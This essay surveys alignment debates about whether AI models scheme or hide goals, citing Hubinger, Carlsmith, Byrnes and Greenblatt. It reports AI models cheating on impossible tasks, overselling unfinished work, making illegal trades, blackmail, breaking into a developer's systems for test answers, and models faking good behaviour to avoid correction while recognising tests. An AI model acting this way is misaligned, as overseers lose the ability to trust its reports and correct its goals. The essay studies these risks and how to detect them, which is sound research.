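The reader's denial of 2023 therefore needs a large amendment. Models now pursue results flexibly and sometimes alarmingly, at least on tasks that look like graded tests. There is much less evidence that they contain a hidden agent with one private goal across all its tasks. A commenter on Byrnes's post says the Hugging Face incident did move in that direction. The models shared messages on an internal board, which served as a makeshift memory for two and a half months, and they went from trying to solve one task to a longer project of breaking into OpenAI's own systems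 for the answers.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* takes a view closer to the reader's. It treats an assistant as a character that the language model simulates, whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist has the impression that this character becomes less coherent as models become more capable. If that is right, it counts against the expectation that greater intelligence brings a single, consistent purpose. The denial would be seriously weakened if researchers found a model pursuing the same unrewarded aim in several unrelated jobs and changing its methods whenever somebody blocked it.

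### Are today's models good enough to build on?

In late 2025 one alignment researcher argued that models already mostly intend what their developers and users intend. His example was a simulated trading agent that made an illegal trade after heavy hints from its managers. The rate of misconduct fell to almost 0% when the instructions clearly discouraged such behaviour and rose to almost 100% when they clearly encouraged it. He concluded that the agent had been trying to please its bosses, as many human subordinates do. He expected each well-behaved model to help people supervise a slightly more capable successor, and thought people could learn from failures along the way, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

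Some readers hadn't found models so well-meaning. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented some that were just what he had been hoping for. Others thought this was an ordinary error, since a made-up quotation will naturally suit the conversation, just as a made-up weather report will look like weather. Clear instructions had settled the trading agent's behaviour, but another reader cited Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks even when the instructions asked it to say if a task couldn't be done.

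Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes that models are trying to do what they should. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, writes that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mainly on tasks that are large, difficult or not easily checked by a program. The researcher's plan needs honest work on supervising the next model's alignment, which is difficult and hard to check, so these faults would appear there.

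Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more positive about the models but still very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most of them pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a median human would want. But he doesn't think this is much evidence about later systems, because people can still read through what a model did and see whether it was wrong. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, gives the same reason in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* for saying that the field was still "on easy mode".

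Early in 2024, Hubinger estimated probabilities for three ways in which models might come to have bad goals. He gave a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe from training on text alone, and has since lowered it to between 1% and 5% because larger models have remained predictors. He put the chance that reinforcement would bring out a bad character at 10% to 15%. This has happened, but so far the bad characters have been easy to recognise. They write down their bad reasons, and some of what they do, such as blackmail, seems to come from fiction about AI. He expects a more capable model to be better at acting as it imagines a real superintelligence would, and a malicious character of that kind would hide much better.

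Hubinger gave the highest figure, 20% to 25%, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. To make money for years, a company has to acquire resources and influence and stay in operation, so this training would reward a model for seeking those things. If the model developed long-term goals of its own, it would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed them. It would then score very well whatever its goals were, and training would no longer correct them. When Hubinger wrote this, he thought developers had done too little training of this kind for anyone to know whether this would happen.

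The optimistic researcher replied that such schemers are possible in theory but training is unlikely to find them, because it starts from human text and from models that are already decent. Hubinger answered that a good starting point won't help if only power-seeking models can earn high rewards. He also worried that a misaligned model wouldn't have to seize power itself if people let it help design its successor.

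Their disagreement is easier to test than most. If developers trained models heavily on long, profitable projects and the models still gave up money and control when told to, with no internal sign that they were pretending, that would be evidence against Hubinger's view. The optimist's view would be weaker if a well-behaved model helped check its successor for serious faults and missed them.

### Strange motives

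Yudkowsky and Soares make the pessimistic case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour in training. In their view, such an AI's favourite world would be worthless by human standards, and a superintelligent AI could bring that world about. Because this theory predicts good behaviour in training, seeing such behaviour is not reassuring. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, agreed with about 90% of the book, though he expects superintelligence later than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

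Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible. He quotes an AI's private reasoning about whether to cheat, in which it kept returning to the phrase "they parted illusions", and admits that this sounds like an alien mind that might betray you. But he thinks odd motives imply only that an AI will act oddly in *some* unfamiliar situations. The book's conclusion also requires that these include the situations that matter most, and that acting oddly means seizing power. Carlsmith thinks the book never properly argues for this.

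He also accuses some pessimists of counting only the evidence that supports their view. Many people became more worried about AI in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Carlsmith argues that they should have become a little less worried each time a later chatbot didn't do anything like that. He thinks models are now close to being able to scheme systematically, yet nobody has seen one conclude that its values are alien to ours and that it should therefore take over. He says he would revise his view if one did. The longer capable models go without doing so, the weaker Yudkowsky and Soares's case becomes, at least while people can follow the models' reasoning.

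The answer depends heavily on how suddenly abilities grow. Carlsmith imagines a computer copy of a human brain that people have come to know well. Promoting it to a powerful job would be risky, but also giving it an untested intelligence drug on the same day would be much riskier. He therefore wants developers to test a model thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more power. He accepts that a very rapid jump in capability would strengthen the pessimists' argument, because people would be relying on tests of what was in effect a different mind.

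### Imitation and search

Byrnes has a different explanation for why current models are fairly nice. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can do impressive things only by copying skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities by copying, and so pick up ordinary human restraint as well. In his view, a system that searches has no such restraint unless somebody builds it in. It would turn the mild idea that human happiness is good into a drive to make happiness as certain as possible, perhaps with drugs.

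In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes says that his warning mostly doesn't apply to today's language models. He doesn't expect this to last, and had already written in *Foom & Doom 2* that many of the reasons for feeling good about language models applied less and less. He believes that only search can take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he expects that either developers will add much more search to language models or another kind of AI will overtake them.

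To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans did something similar when they invented language, science and industry without a textbook. The AIs would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks their errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to judge ideas by results, and after many centuries hardly anything would remain of the human text they started from.

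A commenter pointed out that humans managed all this without being ruthless, thanks to their social instincts. Perhaps a model could imitate the human way of inventing things and keep the instincts too. Byrnes doubts it. He says a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe changed. He made this claim in February 2026, and progress in AI could overturn it more easily than any other part of his case. One brilliant proof wouldn't be enough, because the AIs in the box must build whole new fields, each on top of the last. If language models did that and remained as mild as they are now, his argument would have failed. If their conduct got steadily worse as developers relied more on reinforcement, the optimists would have to explain why learning from human text hadn't prevented this.

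### Lending a con man five dollars

Simplicia thinks that if a model is like the actress, this should show up somewhere in its behaviour. Doomimir won't promise her that there is a test for it that people would survive. A model may behave well now only to gain trust, just as a con man may repay a $5 loan in the hope that you will trust him with more.

How much we can learn from a model's good behaviour depends on how well the model could fake it. If a pretending model had a one in ten chance of giving itself away in each test, it would get through 50 independent tests with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence of honesty. If it slipped only once in a thousand tests, it would get through all 50 about 95% of the time, and a clean record would be almost no evidence. The pretenders that researchers have caught so far were clumsy, so today's good results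 are some evidence of honesty. Hubinger warns that models are getting better at recognising tests, so the same results will be weaker evidence in future.

He therefore puts much of his hope in looking inside the models. A more capable model may be better at acting well while people watch, but it isn't clear that it will be better at not *thinking* about the act. Researchers can test their tools on models they have deliberately trained to deceive. If tools that reliably catch those models found nothing in a very capable one that had spent its training on long, independent tasks, Doomimir ought to become less confident. If the tools showed that a model that had always behaved well was doing so to protect some other aim, that would be strong evidence against Simplicia's view.

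Finding such a model doesn't repair it. Hubinger has the same worry about training against a detector that METR has about penalising detected cheating. The optimistic researcher cites an experiment in which training against a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%, even though nobody updated the detector during training.
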